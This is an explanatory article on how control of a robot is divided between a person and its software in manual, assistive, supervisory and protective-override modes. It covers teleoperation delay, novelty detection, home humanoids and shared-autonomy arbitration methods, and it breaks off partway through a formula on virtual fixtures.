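# Manual, assistive, supervisory and protective-override control of robots: who leads in each mode, and when each suits the task

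## What are the four control modes, and what does it mean to lead?

Manual, assistive, supervisory and protective-override control are four ways to divide control of a robot between a person and the robot's software. In manual mode, the person gives every motion command and the robot only follows them. In assistive mode, the person leads the motion while the robot adjusts the commands or performs parts of the task. In supervisory mode, the person sets goals and monitors the robot, which plans and moves by itself. In a protective override, the robot blocks or replaces a command to prevent harm, then gives control back. "Shared autonomy" and "shared control" are the usual umbrella terms for arrangements in which a person and a robot's software both influence what the robot does, though researchers disagree about which arrangements the terms cover. Surgical robots, powered wheelchairs, cars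 and drones use such arrangements, as do machines that work under the sea, in orbit or among nuclear waste.

In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) argue that full automation suits a task only when engineers can predict the environment with high accuracy and can accept the consequences of a failure. A conveyor belt meets both conditions. If a task fails to meet either one, they argue, it needs some form of human control.

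### One arm in four modes

In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023) built a remotely operated arm that makes the differences easy to see. The arm has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The operator watches two camera views of it on a desktop screen and holds the hand controller of a virtual-reality headset. The task is to pick up three objects and put each in the box of matching colour, first green, then yellow, then red.

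In manual mode, the robot arm copies the operator's hand movements. The operator controls every reach, grip and release, and if the gripper misses the object, the operator notices and tries again.

In assistive mode (Lin and colleagues call it shared control), the operator still moves the gripper across the workspace. An eye tracker follows the operator's gaze, and when it rests on one spot for more than a tenth of a second, the software uses it to infer which object or box the operator has in mind. Once the gripper comes within 50 millimetres of that target, the software selects a grasp or a placement, and the robot performs it when the operator presses a button. The robot therefore handles the last few centimetres of movement, which require the most precision and tire people most.

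In supervisory mode, the robot picks and places all three objects in a pre-planned sequence. The operator confirms the robot's choice of action, watches for a wrong colour or a missed grip, and takes the controls to correct any error.

Lin and colleagues compared those three modes but not protective override, which could work on the same arm. If the operator, in manual mode, swung the gripper towards the rim of a box, a small program that tracks the distance to the rim would slow the arm and stop it before it reached the rim, even if the operator's hand kept going. When the hand moved away, the arm would follow it again. The same program could stop the arm in supervisory mode if the robot's own planned path ran into the box.

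### Three powers

In assistive mode, the operator steers this arm and the software does the gripping, so either could fairly be said to control it. Because "control" is so broad, it helps to define leading as holding one or more of three powers: setting the goal (which object goes into which box), giving the moment-to-moment commands (where the gripper moves right now, and how fast), and prevailing when the person's and the robot's decisions conflict.

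| Mode | Sets the goal | Gives moment-to-moment commands | Prevails in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Person | Person | Person; the robot has no command of its own to oppose |
| Assistive | Person, though the robot may have to guess the goal | Person, while the robot adjusts commands or performs parts of the task | Usually the person; it depends on the arbitration rule |
| Supervisory | Person | Robot | Person, by stepping in soon enough |
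| Protective override | Whoever set it before | Robot, for moments | Robot, until the danger has passed |

Arbitration is the rule that combines the person's command with the robot's, or chooses between them.

Some cells in the table need a caveat, because the border between a goal and a command depends on the level of detail at which a task is described. Abbink and colleagues divide a task such as driving into four levels. At the strategic level, the driver has a destination and works out a route. At the tactical level, the driver carries out a manoeuvre on that route, such as merging. At the operational level, the driver holds a speed or a gap to the car ahead, and at the execution level, muscles or motors receive their signals. The output of each level is the goal of the level below, so someone planning the route would call "merge now" a command, while someone working the pedals would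 call it a goal. On the sorting arm, "green first" is near the top of this hierarchy and the gripper's speed is near the bottom. The table places the border between them, but some people have placed it elsewhere, which causes some of the confusion over names.

In the assistive row, the operator chooses the object, but the software infers that choice from the operator's gaze and acts on the inference. If the inference is wrong, the robot pursues a different goal from the one the operator set, though neither has yet overruled the other. The button protects the operator because the robot's guess has no effect until someone presses it.

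The power to overrule also has a time limit, which a table like this does not show. In the second of their two studies, Lin and colleagues planted errors in the robot's behaviour, which participants could correct only before they confirmed the grasp or placement. A supervisor who notices one second too late that a red object is going into the green box has the same formal authority as one who notices in time, but can no longer correct the error.

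### Why protective override is a different kind of thing

A robot can be in only one of manual, assistive or supervisory mode at a time, because they differ in who steers. A protective override runs on top of whichever mode is active, without changing who normally steers. It does nothing for most of the job and takes over briefly when a command would cause harm.

Car engineers make the same distinction. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). It excludes automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and lane-keeping assistance because these systems intervene only momentarily, in potentially hazardous situations, and do not take over part of the driving on a sustained basis, so the driver's role stays the same. A manufacturer may fit them to a vehicle at any level.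 From Level 3, however, where the automated system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged, SAE counts crash avoidance as part of that system. The protective layer is therefore easiest to see when a person drives. When the robot drives, the layer can become indistinguishable from the rest of the robot's software, unless engineers build it as a separate safety filter that checks the planner's intended actions.

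Unlike assistance, override can also work without an estimate of what the person is trying to achieve, because it only has to recognise a harmful motion. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely driven ground robots, separates safeguarded driving from shared control on the grounds that a safeguard rejects a dangerous command but neither infers the operator's intent nor works out a better path.

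Many authors use "override" for a person who takes control away from a machine, while others use it for a machine that refuses a person. It is clearer to say that the machine *overrides* and that a person who stops or corrects a leading robot *intervenes*.

### No standard list of modes exists

The four modes above are a convenient way to divide the field, but other authors divide it differently. *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues, 2021) gives three classes: direct control, supervisory control, and shared control for everything in between. *Supervised autonomous control, shared control, and teleoperation for space servicing* describes a space robot system that offered all three modes named in the title. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use large language models, divides control into teleoperation,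 semi-autonomy and full autonomy. *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator* (2025) distinguishes remote control, autonomous control, and a hybrid called "autonomous remote control" for a household robot that fetches objects.

Sources often use the same name for different arrangements, which is more confusing than using different names for the same one. In the household study, the "autonomous" robot acts on commands from its operator or user, which makes it supervisory in the terms used above. The language-model review uses "teleoperation" for a set-up in which the model translates an operator's high-level commands into low-level robot actions. The software gives the moment-to-moment commands in that set-up, but a reader who took "teleoperation" to mean manual driving would think the operator did.

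*Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) described an interface from the Idaho National Laboratory for driving small wheeled robots inside buildings, out of the operator's sight. It had four modes. In tele mode the operator did all the driving by joystick. Safe mode was the same, except that the robot slowed as it approached an obstacle and stopped about two inches short of it. In shared mode the robot found its own way, accepted redirection from the operator, and displayed short scripted questions when something blocked its path. In autonomous mode the operator assigned whole tasks, such as patrolling or searching a region, and the robot handled the navigation and all the decisions along the way.

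"Shared" means different things in different systems. In the Idaho experiments, participants in shared mode were told to let the robot drive. If they moved the joystick, the robot gave way for a time and then carried on. The person could take over, but the robot gave the moment-to-moment commands, so this mode is a form of supervisory control. The experiments compared it with safe mode, in which the person drove, so it is a misreading to cite them as evidence about assistance. On Lin's sorting arm, "shared control" means that the person moves the arm and the robot closes the gripper.

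Feng and colleagues also list four modes: direct teleoperation, safeguarded teleoperation, shared-control teleoperation and supervised autonomy. Their list starts much like Idaho's but differs in the middle.

| Label | Who gives the moment-to-moment commands | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Tele (Idaho) | Person | Manual |
| Safe (Idaho) | Person, until an obstacle is close | Manual with a protective override |
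| Shared (Idaho) | Robot, except while the person redirects it | Supervisory |
| Autonomous (Idaho) | Robot | Supervisory, with the person acting only through tasks |
| Direct teleoperation | Person | Manual |
| Safeguarded teleoperation | Person, unless the robot rejects a command | Manual with a protective override |
| Shared-control teleoperation | Both | Assistive, shading into supervisory |
| Supervised autonomy | Robot | Supervisory |

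Both lists count the protective layer as a separate mode, which is reasonable for a machine with a mode switch because the operator needs to know whether the layer is on. In the Idaho system, the operator sometimes needs to switch it off. Bruemmer and colleagues recommend tele mode for pushing open a door or moving a chair, which a robot can't do if it stops two inches from every object.

The labels match the modes only loosely. Feng and colleagues treat their modes as points on a continuum, and they note that working systems blend them and shift authority with the terrain, the robot's abilities and the operator's workload. A small change in software can also move a decision between the robot and the person without changing the mode's label. In an early version of the Idaho shared mode, a stuck robot started to free itself without asking. This confused some participants, and video from the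 trial showed that the confusion could turn into what the designers called a fight for control. They changed the program so that the robot asked permission first, which let the person decide whether the manoeuvre began, but the mode was still called "shared mode".

### Where the terms came from

Abbink and colleagues trace supervisory control to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan on the control of remote robots. A human supervisor set intermediate goals one after another, and the robot had to reach some goals independently, which required less of it than full autonomy does. According to Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, the idea was meant for settings where direct control was infeasible, such as work across a long signal delay. Engineers soon applied the term to many kinds of remote operation, which led to confusion about its meaning.

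Shared control appeared in the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where software monitored the operator's inputs, inferred the intended task, and took control actions to suit it. Researchers at the time classed it as a form of supervisory control, alongside traded control. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank, writing about undersea robots, distinguished the two by whether the person and machine are active at the same time, as in shared control, or take turns, as in traded control.

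Shared autonomy appeared about twenty years after shared control. Hagenow and colleagues trace it to work such as ROTEX, a German space-robot experiment of the early 1990s that used local sensor feedback for tasks like turning a shaft. ROTEX's developers used the two terms interchangeably from the start.

Attempts to define these terms have not produced agreement. Abbink and colleagues define shared control as joint action, in one continuous loop of perceiving and acting, on a task that either party could do alone under ideal circumstances. This definition excludes traded control and arguably also Lin's "shared control", in which the hand moves the arm and then the software grips. In 2021, Selvaggio and colleagues proposed that a person sets the robot's level of autonomy in shared control, while the system adjusts it automatically in shared autonomy. But the later survey that Selvaggio wrote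 with Hagenow treats the two terms as synonyms again.

The survey's figures suggest that this was realistic. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control or shared autonomy from 2020 to 2024. They classed 32 as blending the two inputs, 14 as supervisory control and 12 as traded control. Researchers who use either term build nearly every arrangement between manual driving and full autonomy.

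### Levels of automation, and what a number leaves out

Another tradition uses numbered levels of automation instead of names, ranking systems by how much the machine does. Sheridan's well-known scale has ten levels, from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything, and SAE's has six. These scales are useful when one party's role grows as the other's shrinks, and they give regulators and buyers a level to cite. But leadership has at least three parts, which a single rank can't describe separately. A car whose only automation is automatic emergency braking is at SAE Level 0, "No Driving Automation", although the machine can briefly act against the driver's inputs. One level can also combine several facts. On a scale by Endsley and Kaber, which Abbink and colleagues quote, "shared control" means that the person and computer both generate options, the person alone selects one,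 and both carry it out. A reader given only the level's number can't work out that division. Selvaggio and colleagues add that most scales come from a single domain, such as surgery or road vehicles, and are hard to apply to another.

### Leadership can differ by function within one task

A single mode name may be too coarse to describe a whole task. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 sources, including documents from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the standards body ISO. They sorted the requirements into 21 kinds and marked each kind as human-led, robot-led, shared, or some mixture of these. They marked starting and configuring the system as human-led, and entering a safe mode and announcing a change of mode as robot-led.

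Their account of a failure shows that the lead can move quickly, even within a single job in supervisory mode. The robot leads in detecting the fault and, if necessary, puts itself into a safe state. It then has to report the type and severity of the error so that the person, who typically leads in choosing the response, can do so. Both carry out the response. For some industrial robots, a person also controls the restart, because one requirement allows autonomous operation to resume only after a deliberate restart from outside the shared workspace.

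These requirements describe what engineers ought to build, and real machines depart from them. The person supervising Lin's sorting arm watched through cameras and had to notice the robot's errors, decide what to do and correct them by hand. This counts as supervision, although in the taxonomy's version the robot leads fault detection. Some researchers therefore allocate control subtask by subtask. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) measures how responsibility is distributed across the subtasks of a job such as drilling. In its semi-autonomous mode, the robot takes the steps that need precision, and the person interprets the target and guides the coarse movement. The paper measures the operator's workload separately, by questionnaire, because having less control may not feel like less work.

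The sources agree least on whether the person or the robot should have the final say. For Mavridou and colleagues, the robot may stabilise itself, but human authority to take over or shut it down remains the final layer when automated safeguards fail. The five specialists they interviewed were less sure that control should flow mainly from person to robot, and described situations, especially under error, uncertainty or time pressure, in which the robot must temporarily take over from the person. Feng and colleagues leave the choice to the designer, so some safeguarded robots let the operator force through a rejected command and others do not.

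## When should a person drive the robot directly?

Direct driving suits tasks that the robot has never learned and that a person can work out on the spot, as long as the picture is good and the delay is short. A robot in manual mode contributes no judgement, so the quality of the work is limited by how clearly and quickly the person sees the scene. People often want remote robots in places where one of these conditions fails, such as the seabed or the Moon.

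### The manual control loop

Suppose a person in a virtual-reality headset drives a humanoid robot to take a glass from a shelf. Person and robot go through the same five steps, over and over, until the robot is holding the glass:

1. The robot's cameras send a picture to the headset.
2. The person judges where the glass is and decides on the next movement.
3. The person moves a hand, and sensors measure the movement.
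4. Software converts it into a movement that the robot's joints can make.
5. The robot moves, and its cameras (and sometimes its force or touch sensors) send back the result.

*Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) surveys the equipment for each step. A joystick or keyboard is enough for a simple robot. To drive a humanoid, the operator may wear a suit of motion sensors or an exoskeleton, or stand in front of cameras that track the body. The fourth step, which engineers call retargeting, has to allow for the differences between the operator's body and the robot's. A common method copies the rotation of the operator's wrist and multiplies the distance it travels by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.8, a hand movement of 10 centimetres moves the robot's hand 8 centimetres. The software then calculates joint angles that put the robot's hand there without exceeding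 the range of any joint. At this level of control, the operator has to avoid obstacles, such as the other glasses on the shelf.

A humanoid on two legs is rarely in purely manual mode, because it has to stay upright. Its software usually includes a stabiliser, which alters the operator's commands when they would tip the robot over. The operator controls the robot's hands while the software keeps it balanced.

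Even with a perfect connection, the operator's reaction time limits how quickly they can correct the robot. According to Darvish and colleagues, people take about 250 to 300 milliseconds to react to something they see, but only 100 to 150 milliseconds to react to something they feel. An operator who could feel a glass start to slip from the robot's gripper would therefore tighten the grip in about half the time of one who could only see it.

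### What the operator cannot see or feel

Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, compares the operator's view to looking into a room through a keyhole. The operator needs to know where the robot's body is relative to everything around it, but a single camera shows little of that.

In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) asked three students to stack blocks, move a peg from one hole to another and fit a plate with a hole in it over a peg. They used a remote arm that copied their arm movements, and watched it on a television screen. The flat picture gave them little sense of depth, so at first they judged distance by the shadows of the gripper's jaws. Later they learned to move the object back and forth around its target until it looked right. This worked well with a live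 picture, but when the picture was delayed they could no longer do it, and they often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it.

Black had also switched off the arm's force feedback, so the students could not feel contact. They sometimes pressed the jaws into the table so hard that the arm could only move upwards, and sometimes made several more moves before they corrected it.

That arm had the same arrangement of joints as a human arm and followed the operator with negligible error. Many robots match the human body less well, and their operators face a further difficulty that Black's results don't cover. For instance, a gripper with two jaws can't roll a glass between its fingers, so the operator has to plan a grasp that a human hand would never need.

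Headsets can restore some of the missing depth by showing each eye its own picture, but operators often feel motion sickness when the robot walks. This happens because a robot's cameras often don't steady the image as human eyes do when the head moves.

### Communication delay and the move-and-wait habit

In the early 1960s, Sheridan and Ferrell measured how long people took to do a simple handling task when they saw the result late (*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*). Participants grasped a small block with an arm that moved in two directions, at delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. They took longer as the delay grew, but they could still do the task.

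Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators coped with the delay by adopting a "move-and-wait" strategy on their own. The operator makes a short movement without feedback, then waits for the picture to catch up before making the next one. An operator who kept moving would be correcting errors from several seconds earlier and would overshoot. Other experiments by the same group suggested that even a 0.3-second delay was enough to break continuous hand-eye coordination.

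The cost of move-and-wait is predictable. Each pause adds one delay plus a short reaction time, so the total is roughly

T ≈ T₀ + N × (d + r)

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of pauses, d is the delay and r is the reaction time, about 0.2 seconds. Take a task that lasts 6 seconds with a live picture and needs ten pauses with a delayed one. With a delay of 3.5 seconds it takes 6 + 10 × 3.7 = 43 seconds, and the pauses account for 37 of them.

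Ferrell's arm could move in only two directions and grip. Black tested whether the result held for an arm that could move and turn in every direction. He delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds, using one video recorder to record the tape and a second to play it back. Across 360 trials, some with the delay and some without, students took about ten times as long to do each task when the picture was delayed. Every student adopted move-and-wait without being told to, and the total time again rose in proportion to the number of waits.

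The factor of ten doesn't carry over to other systems. Black called it a coincidence of that particular delay, and he had only three participants. It may also make manual control look better than it was. When a student made a serious error, Black stopped the trial and reran it later, so the times cover only successful attempts.

His breakdown of the tasks shows that delay slowed the final placing of the object more than carrying it across the table, because precise placement takes many small moves, each followed by a wait. With a live picture, the students positioned the plate over a half-inch peg about as fast whether its hole was 0.625 inches or a full inch across, but with the delay, the smaller hole took significantly longer. Waiting was also physically difficult, since the operator's hand had to stay still for 3.5 seconds at a time and breathing alone was enough to make it drift.

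People seem to move and pause naturally when the robot's response is delayed. In a later experiment, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, participants steered a robot arm along a path at delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began to move and pause in the early trials, and the researchers had to set a pace and a time limit to counter this.

The formula also shows why designers move away from manual control when signals are delayed. In the example above, an arm that moved twice as fast would save 3 seconds at most, while removing five of the ten pauses would save more than 18. Designers often can't shorten the delay itself. By Black's figures, a signal takes five to six seconds to travel to the Moon and back through a relay satellite. Sending the force of contact back to the operator's hand may make matters worse, because a push that arrives late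 can set the hand and the robot arm swinging against each other. Designers can instead let the robot handle the precise part using its own sensors, which avoids the signal delay, and leave the person to choose what it does next. The supervisory control that Ferrell and Sheridan proposed in 1967 works this way.

A long delay may rule out manual control of a machine that can't stop and wait. Murphy gives the example of DarkStar, an uncrewed aircraft whose satellite link had a seven-second delay. Its display was also unsuited to real-time flying, and even experts could not take over in time when something went wrong.

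### Why novelty favours the person

The main argument for manual control is that a person can cope with a situation nobody prepared for. A robot's software has methods for the tasks its engineers programmed or trained it to do, but for other tasks it may have neither a method nor a sensible goal. A person who finds a door jammed can give up on the door and look for a window.

Murphy's list of suitable conditions for remotely operated robots fits this argument. The task is unstructured and doesn't repeat, the workspace can't be rearranged to suit a machine, and important parts of the work require hand-eye coordination or object recognition. The list also requires a communication link that can carry the data needed for the display, and trained operators who are readily available. Because it covers systems in which the robot does some of the work, the list supports involving a person more strongly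 than it supports having that person make every movement.

Training matters because the operator may be new to the situation too. Black's students had never used a remote arm, and even on tasks as simple as stacking two blocks, they needed four and a half hours of practice before their times levelled off. Driving over rough ground is harder. Feng and colleagues note that the remote driver of a ground robot knows the terrain only through what the robot sends back. Experienced operators are better at predicting how the robot will behave on it, while novices rely on explicit feedback and drive more cautiously, so two people may make different decisions about the same slope.

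A poor connection, which delays or narrows the operator's picture, does the most harm in unfamiliar tasks, and these are also the tasks that most need a human driver. In an unfamiliar task the operator has no memorised movements to fall back on and depends on the picture at every step. Black kept changing where the objects started because students who had memorised the movements could have made them "blindfolded", which would have made his delay data worthless.

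A task can also be new as a whole while most of its parts are familiar. A robot that has never prepared a room for guests may still be able to carry a plate. In that case, the task's novelty is a good reason for the person to choose the goal and the order of the steps, but a weak reason to guide the gripper through each one.

### How a robot can estimate novelty

A robot could hand unfamiliar situations to a person if it could recognise them. One family of methods measures distance from the training data. The robot's neural network turns each camera image x into a list of numbers z(x), its features, which place similar images close together. The software stores the features zᵢ of the training images and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest one:

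s(x) = minᵢ ‖z(x) − zᵢ‖

Engineers then choose a threshold, for example the score that 95% of familiar test images stay below. An image that scores above the threshold counts as novel, so a 95% threshold sets off a false alarm for about one familiar image in twenty.

Another approach compares several models. Engineers train, say, five copies of the robot's control policy (the network that turns images into actions) on the same task, starting each from different random values. Each copy m proposes an action aₘ, and the software measures how far the proposals spread around their average ā:

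u(x) = (1/M) × Σₘ ‖aₘ − ā‖²

where M is the number of copies. Training forces the copies to agree on familiar images. Nothing forces them to agree elsewhere, so a wide spread suggests that the situation is new.

Both scores can be low when the robot is about to make a mistake. The features keep what was useful in training and may discard a detail that matters now. If every cup in the training data was plastic, a thin glass of the same shape may have nearly the same features, and the robot will squeeze it just as hard. The five copies learned from the same data, so they may all make this error without disagreeing. A single model's confidence is an even weaker guide. A network that has to divide 100% between "cup", "bowl" and "plate" may give 98% to "bowl" for an image of a bicycle helmet, because it has no option for "none of these".

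The scores can also be high when the robot doesn't need help. New wallpaper, for example, changes the image but not the task. If an obstacle can be passed on either side, some copies may go left and others right, so they disagree even though both routes are good. A novelty score is useful evidence for deciding when to call a person, but a low score doesn't prove that the robot can handle the task.

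### How much is still new to a robot in 2026

With better training, fewer situations count as novel. In September 2026, the American company Figure published results for humanoid robots tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never been in. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour, but with the same task-specific data and other training conditions, completed it in 9%. The dataset draws on more than 16 million videos uploaded by paid contributors, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*.

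If the company's own figures are accurate, that data makes an unfamiliar living room much less of an obstacle. But only the homes and objects were new. The robots had already trained on the same chores elsewhere, so the trials give little evidence of how they would handle a chore they had never practised. Even on familiar chores, they left the task unfinished in 44% of trials.

Figure's earlier work in a car factory is an example of a job in which almost nothing is new. Its previous model placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in 2025, over about 1,250 operating hours, according to Market Business News. The job was repetitive, and BMW had added safety barriers and improved the factory's wireless network.

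### Home humanoids with a remote driver

NEO, a household robot from 1X, works alone by default, but the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee drives it remotely through a chore it hasn't learned. According to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, the employee wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. The session starts only after the owner gives permission by voice or phone, and lights at the robot's ears change colour while a person is driving.

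Remote operators still seem to do most of the harder work. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO can do only the most basic tasks by itself, such as opening a door, and that anything longer than about 30 seconds is probably too much for it. 1X's own videos are more flattering, showing the robot watering a plant and carrying a mug to the kitchen. Neither source gives the share of chores that people perform remotely, and promotional videos are a poor way to estimate it. Token Runner, a little-known site, checked ten videos from six robot makers for *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). It found claims of autonomy in three, all from Figure, and no disclosure in any of the ten of when a person was steering.

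There is also little evidence from ordinary homes. In April, 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at its California factory, but the first robots were going to its own laboratory and internal home tests. It planned customer deliveries for later that year.

A robot can still be slow when a person drives it. In an early press test reported by SMARTmania, a person drove NEO the whole time, but it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. Better hands may help with part of this. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes new hands for NEO that sense touch and control their own force, but says the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

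Manual control in a home also reduces privacy, because the operator has to see the home to work in it. 1X promises to blur people and to let owners mark rooms as off limits. But blurring people doesn't hide other private things, such as letters on a table, and the robot can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

1X presents remote driving as a temporary stage. Each session produces training data, so the robot should need less help with a similar chore next time. Murphy would call this a workaround. She sees remote control as usually a workaround for robots meant to replace a person's labour, but as the goal for robots meant to let a person act somewhere else. NEO could also serve the second purpose, since owners can put on a headset and drive it themselves from anywhere in the world.

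## How can a robot assist while the person leads?

The person who drove NEO through its press test presumably knew what to do but was slow at making the robot do it. Assistance makes the robot easier to control, which matters most when the controls are poor. A robot's hand can move in three directions and turn about three axes, and its gripper opens and closes. A joystick moves in only two or three directions, so the operator has to switch it between groups of movements. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) notes that such controls make the work tedious and many goals impossible to achieve.

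### From a push on the joystick to a helpful movement

Assistance usually has three steps, which the software repeats many times a second. It infers the person's goal, computes a command that would serve that goal, and combines this command with the person's. For example, a person might use a joystick to guide a robot arm to a mug on the left when there is also a bowl on the right.

To infer the goal, the software compares how likely each push would be from someone who wanted the mug and from someone who wanted the bowl. Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a probability for each goal:

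P(g | u) = P(u | g) × P(g) / Σ P(u | g′) × P(g′)

where g is a goal, u is the person's input and the sum runs over all the goals. Suppose the mug and the bowl start at 50% each, and a push to the left is four times as likely from someone who wants the mug. One such push raises the mug to 80%, a second to 94% and a third to 98%.

The "four times" figure has to come from a model of the person. Javdani and colleagues assume that people roughly minimise some quantity, such as the distance left to travel, so the probability of an input falls exponentially as that quantity rises. Their software counts only the person's inputs as evidence of what the person wants. If it also counted the robot's movements, the probability it gave to the mug would rise simply because the robot had started moving towards it.

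Other designers train neural networks to recognise intentions from gaze, movement or the electrical activity of muscles. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025), these networks can be very accurate with enough data. But they perform poorly on intentions that were missing from their training, and it is hard to see how they reach an answer.

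Computing the helpful command can be simple. In an experiment from *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), the software draws a straight line from the gripper to the object. The robot's command follows that line at 10 centimetres a second and slows near the end. On a cluttered table, the software would need a motion planner to find a way around the obstacles.

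Arbitration then decides how much of each command reaches the motors. A common rule, which engineers call linear blending, takes a weighted average:

u = (1 − a) · u_person + a · u_robot

The weight *a* runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (full robot control). If *a* is 0.6, and the person commands 10 cm/s forwards while the robot commands 10 cm/s to the left, the arm moves forwards at 4 cm/s and left at 6 cm/s.

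Many systems raise *a* as their confidence about the goal increases. With two goals, one simple measure of confidence is the gap between their probabilities. If *a* equals that gap, it is 0 before the person touches the joystick, 0.6 after one push towards the mug and 0.88 after two. The person therefore starts the movement, and the robot gradually takes over.

### When two good commands make a bad one

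Averaging works well when the two commands are variations on one plan. Now suppose a powered wheelchair approaches a pillar. The person steers left of it (−1) and the robot steers right of it (+1), and either route would be safe. With a = 0.5, the blend is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0

which sends the chair straight into the pillar.

A different fixed weight may avoid the crash, but a wide range of weights would still cause it. The blended command in this example equals 2a − 1, so if every command between −0.3 and +0.3 hits the pillar, any a between 0.35 and 0.65 causes a collision. A rule that raises a smoothly from 0 to 1 as confidence grows has to pass through that range.

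Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, proves a general version of this point. If either the person or the robot has more than one plausible route, linear blending does not, in general, give the best combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the person, however the designer defines agreement. Trautman also shows why the weights are hard to tune. Roughly equal weights can cause a collision, a heavy weight on the robot overrides a person whose choice was safe, and a heavy weight on the person leaves them without help. He accepts that blending is the best solution when the person and the robot each have only one plausible route.

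His remedy is to keep several routes open until the software has compared them with what the person seems to want. In simplified form, the software gives each pair of routes, h for the person and f for the robot, a score:

score(h, f) = P(h) × P(f) × exp(−(h − f)² / 2γ)

P(h) is the probability that the person intends h, and P(f) is high for safe, efficient routes. The last factor penalises disagreement between h and f, more heavily when γ is smaller. The robot follows the f in the highest-scoring pair.

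Suppose the robot rates passing the pillar on the right at 0.6 and on the left at 0.4, the person clearly wants to go left, and γ is 1. Going right scores 0.6 × e⁻² ≈ 0.08 and going left scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the robot goes left, as the person wants. The route into the pillar scores almost zero because P(f) is close to zero there.

A designer could instead keep the average and add a guard that ignores any unsafe command from the person. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, describes how such a guard might go wrong. A robot is heading for a service lift, but a crowd waiting for another lift blocks the hallway. The operator hears that the crowd's lift is coming, knows that the way will soon clear, and sends the robot straight ahead. The guard detects only the people in the way, so it ignores the command, and the robot gets stuck at the edge of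 the crowd.

This is a thought experiment, and Trautman did not test the method for the 2015 paper. His claim that it is optimal also depends on the software having the right probabilities for the person and the surroundings, which nobody knows in advance. He reports that a similar model did well in real crowds, but that robot had no operator. His proof is therefore a stronger argument against careless averaging than for his method.

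### Helping before the goal is clear

A system that helps only once it is confident of the person's goal may help too late. When two objects stand side by side, the software may not identify which one the person wants until the gripper has almost reached it, and by then the person has done most of the work.

Javdani and colleagues' method, hindsight optimisation, lets the robot help while the goal is still uncertain. For each movement m that the robot could make, the software averages the remaining cost over all the goals:

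Q(m) = Σ P(g) × Q_g(m)

where Q_g(m) is the cost of making movement m and then continuing to goal g in the best possible way. The robot chooses the movement with the lowest average.

Suppose the mug is 40 centimetres ahead of the gripper and 30 to the left, and the bowl is 40 ahead and 30 to the right, so each is 50 centimetres away. The software tries to minimise the average distance left to travel, weighted by how likely the person is to want each object. Moving 10 centimetres straight ahead leaves 42.4 centimetres to either object. Moving 10 centimetres towards the mug leaves 40 centimetres to the mug but 48.2 to the bowl, which averages 44.1 if the two are equally likely. Straight ahead is therefore the better move, even though the software can't yet tell which object the person wants. If the probability of the mug rises to 90%, the average for moving towards the mug falls to 40.8, so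 the robot turns towards it.

Choosing the best action while the goal is hidden is a problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and solving it exactly takes far too much computation. The software simplifies it by choosing each movement as if the true goal will be revealed immediately afterward, and the method is named after this shortcut. As a result, the robot never moves just to test how the person reacts. Javdani and colleagues think users would find such test movements frustrating.

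In a user study, people drove a robot arm to grasp objects with help from either hindsight optimisation or a standard system that predicted one goal and blended the person's input with motion towards it. People finished significantly faster and gave less input with hindsight optimisation, but they tended to prefer the blending system. They described a trade-off between speed and keeping control. Their preference surprised the researchers, because earlier work had closely linked satisfaction to speed.

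A longer paper on the method, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), also applied it to a person and a robot working as a team. There, the method reduced the time people spent idle and the number of collisions between person and robot, compared with systems that predict first and then act. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) reports that the method also improved efficiency in a feeding task.

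All these systems need a list of possible goals. If the person wants to do something that isn't on the list, such as pushing the mug aside or picking up a coin, the robot will try to help with something else.

### Guides, limits and divided work

A robot can also help without inferring a goal. Virtual fixtures are software guides that work like a ruler held against a pencil. The ruler keeps the line straight, while the person decides when to draw and where to stop. One kind of fixture splits the person's movement into a part along a planned path and a part across it, and shrinks the sideways part:

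u = u_along + c · u_across

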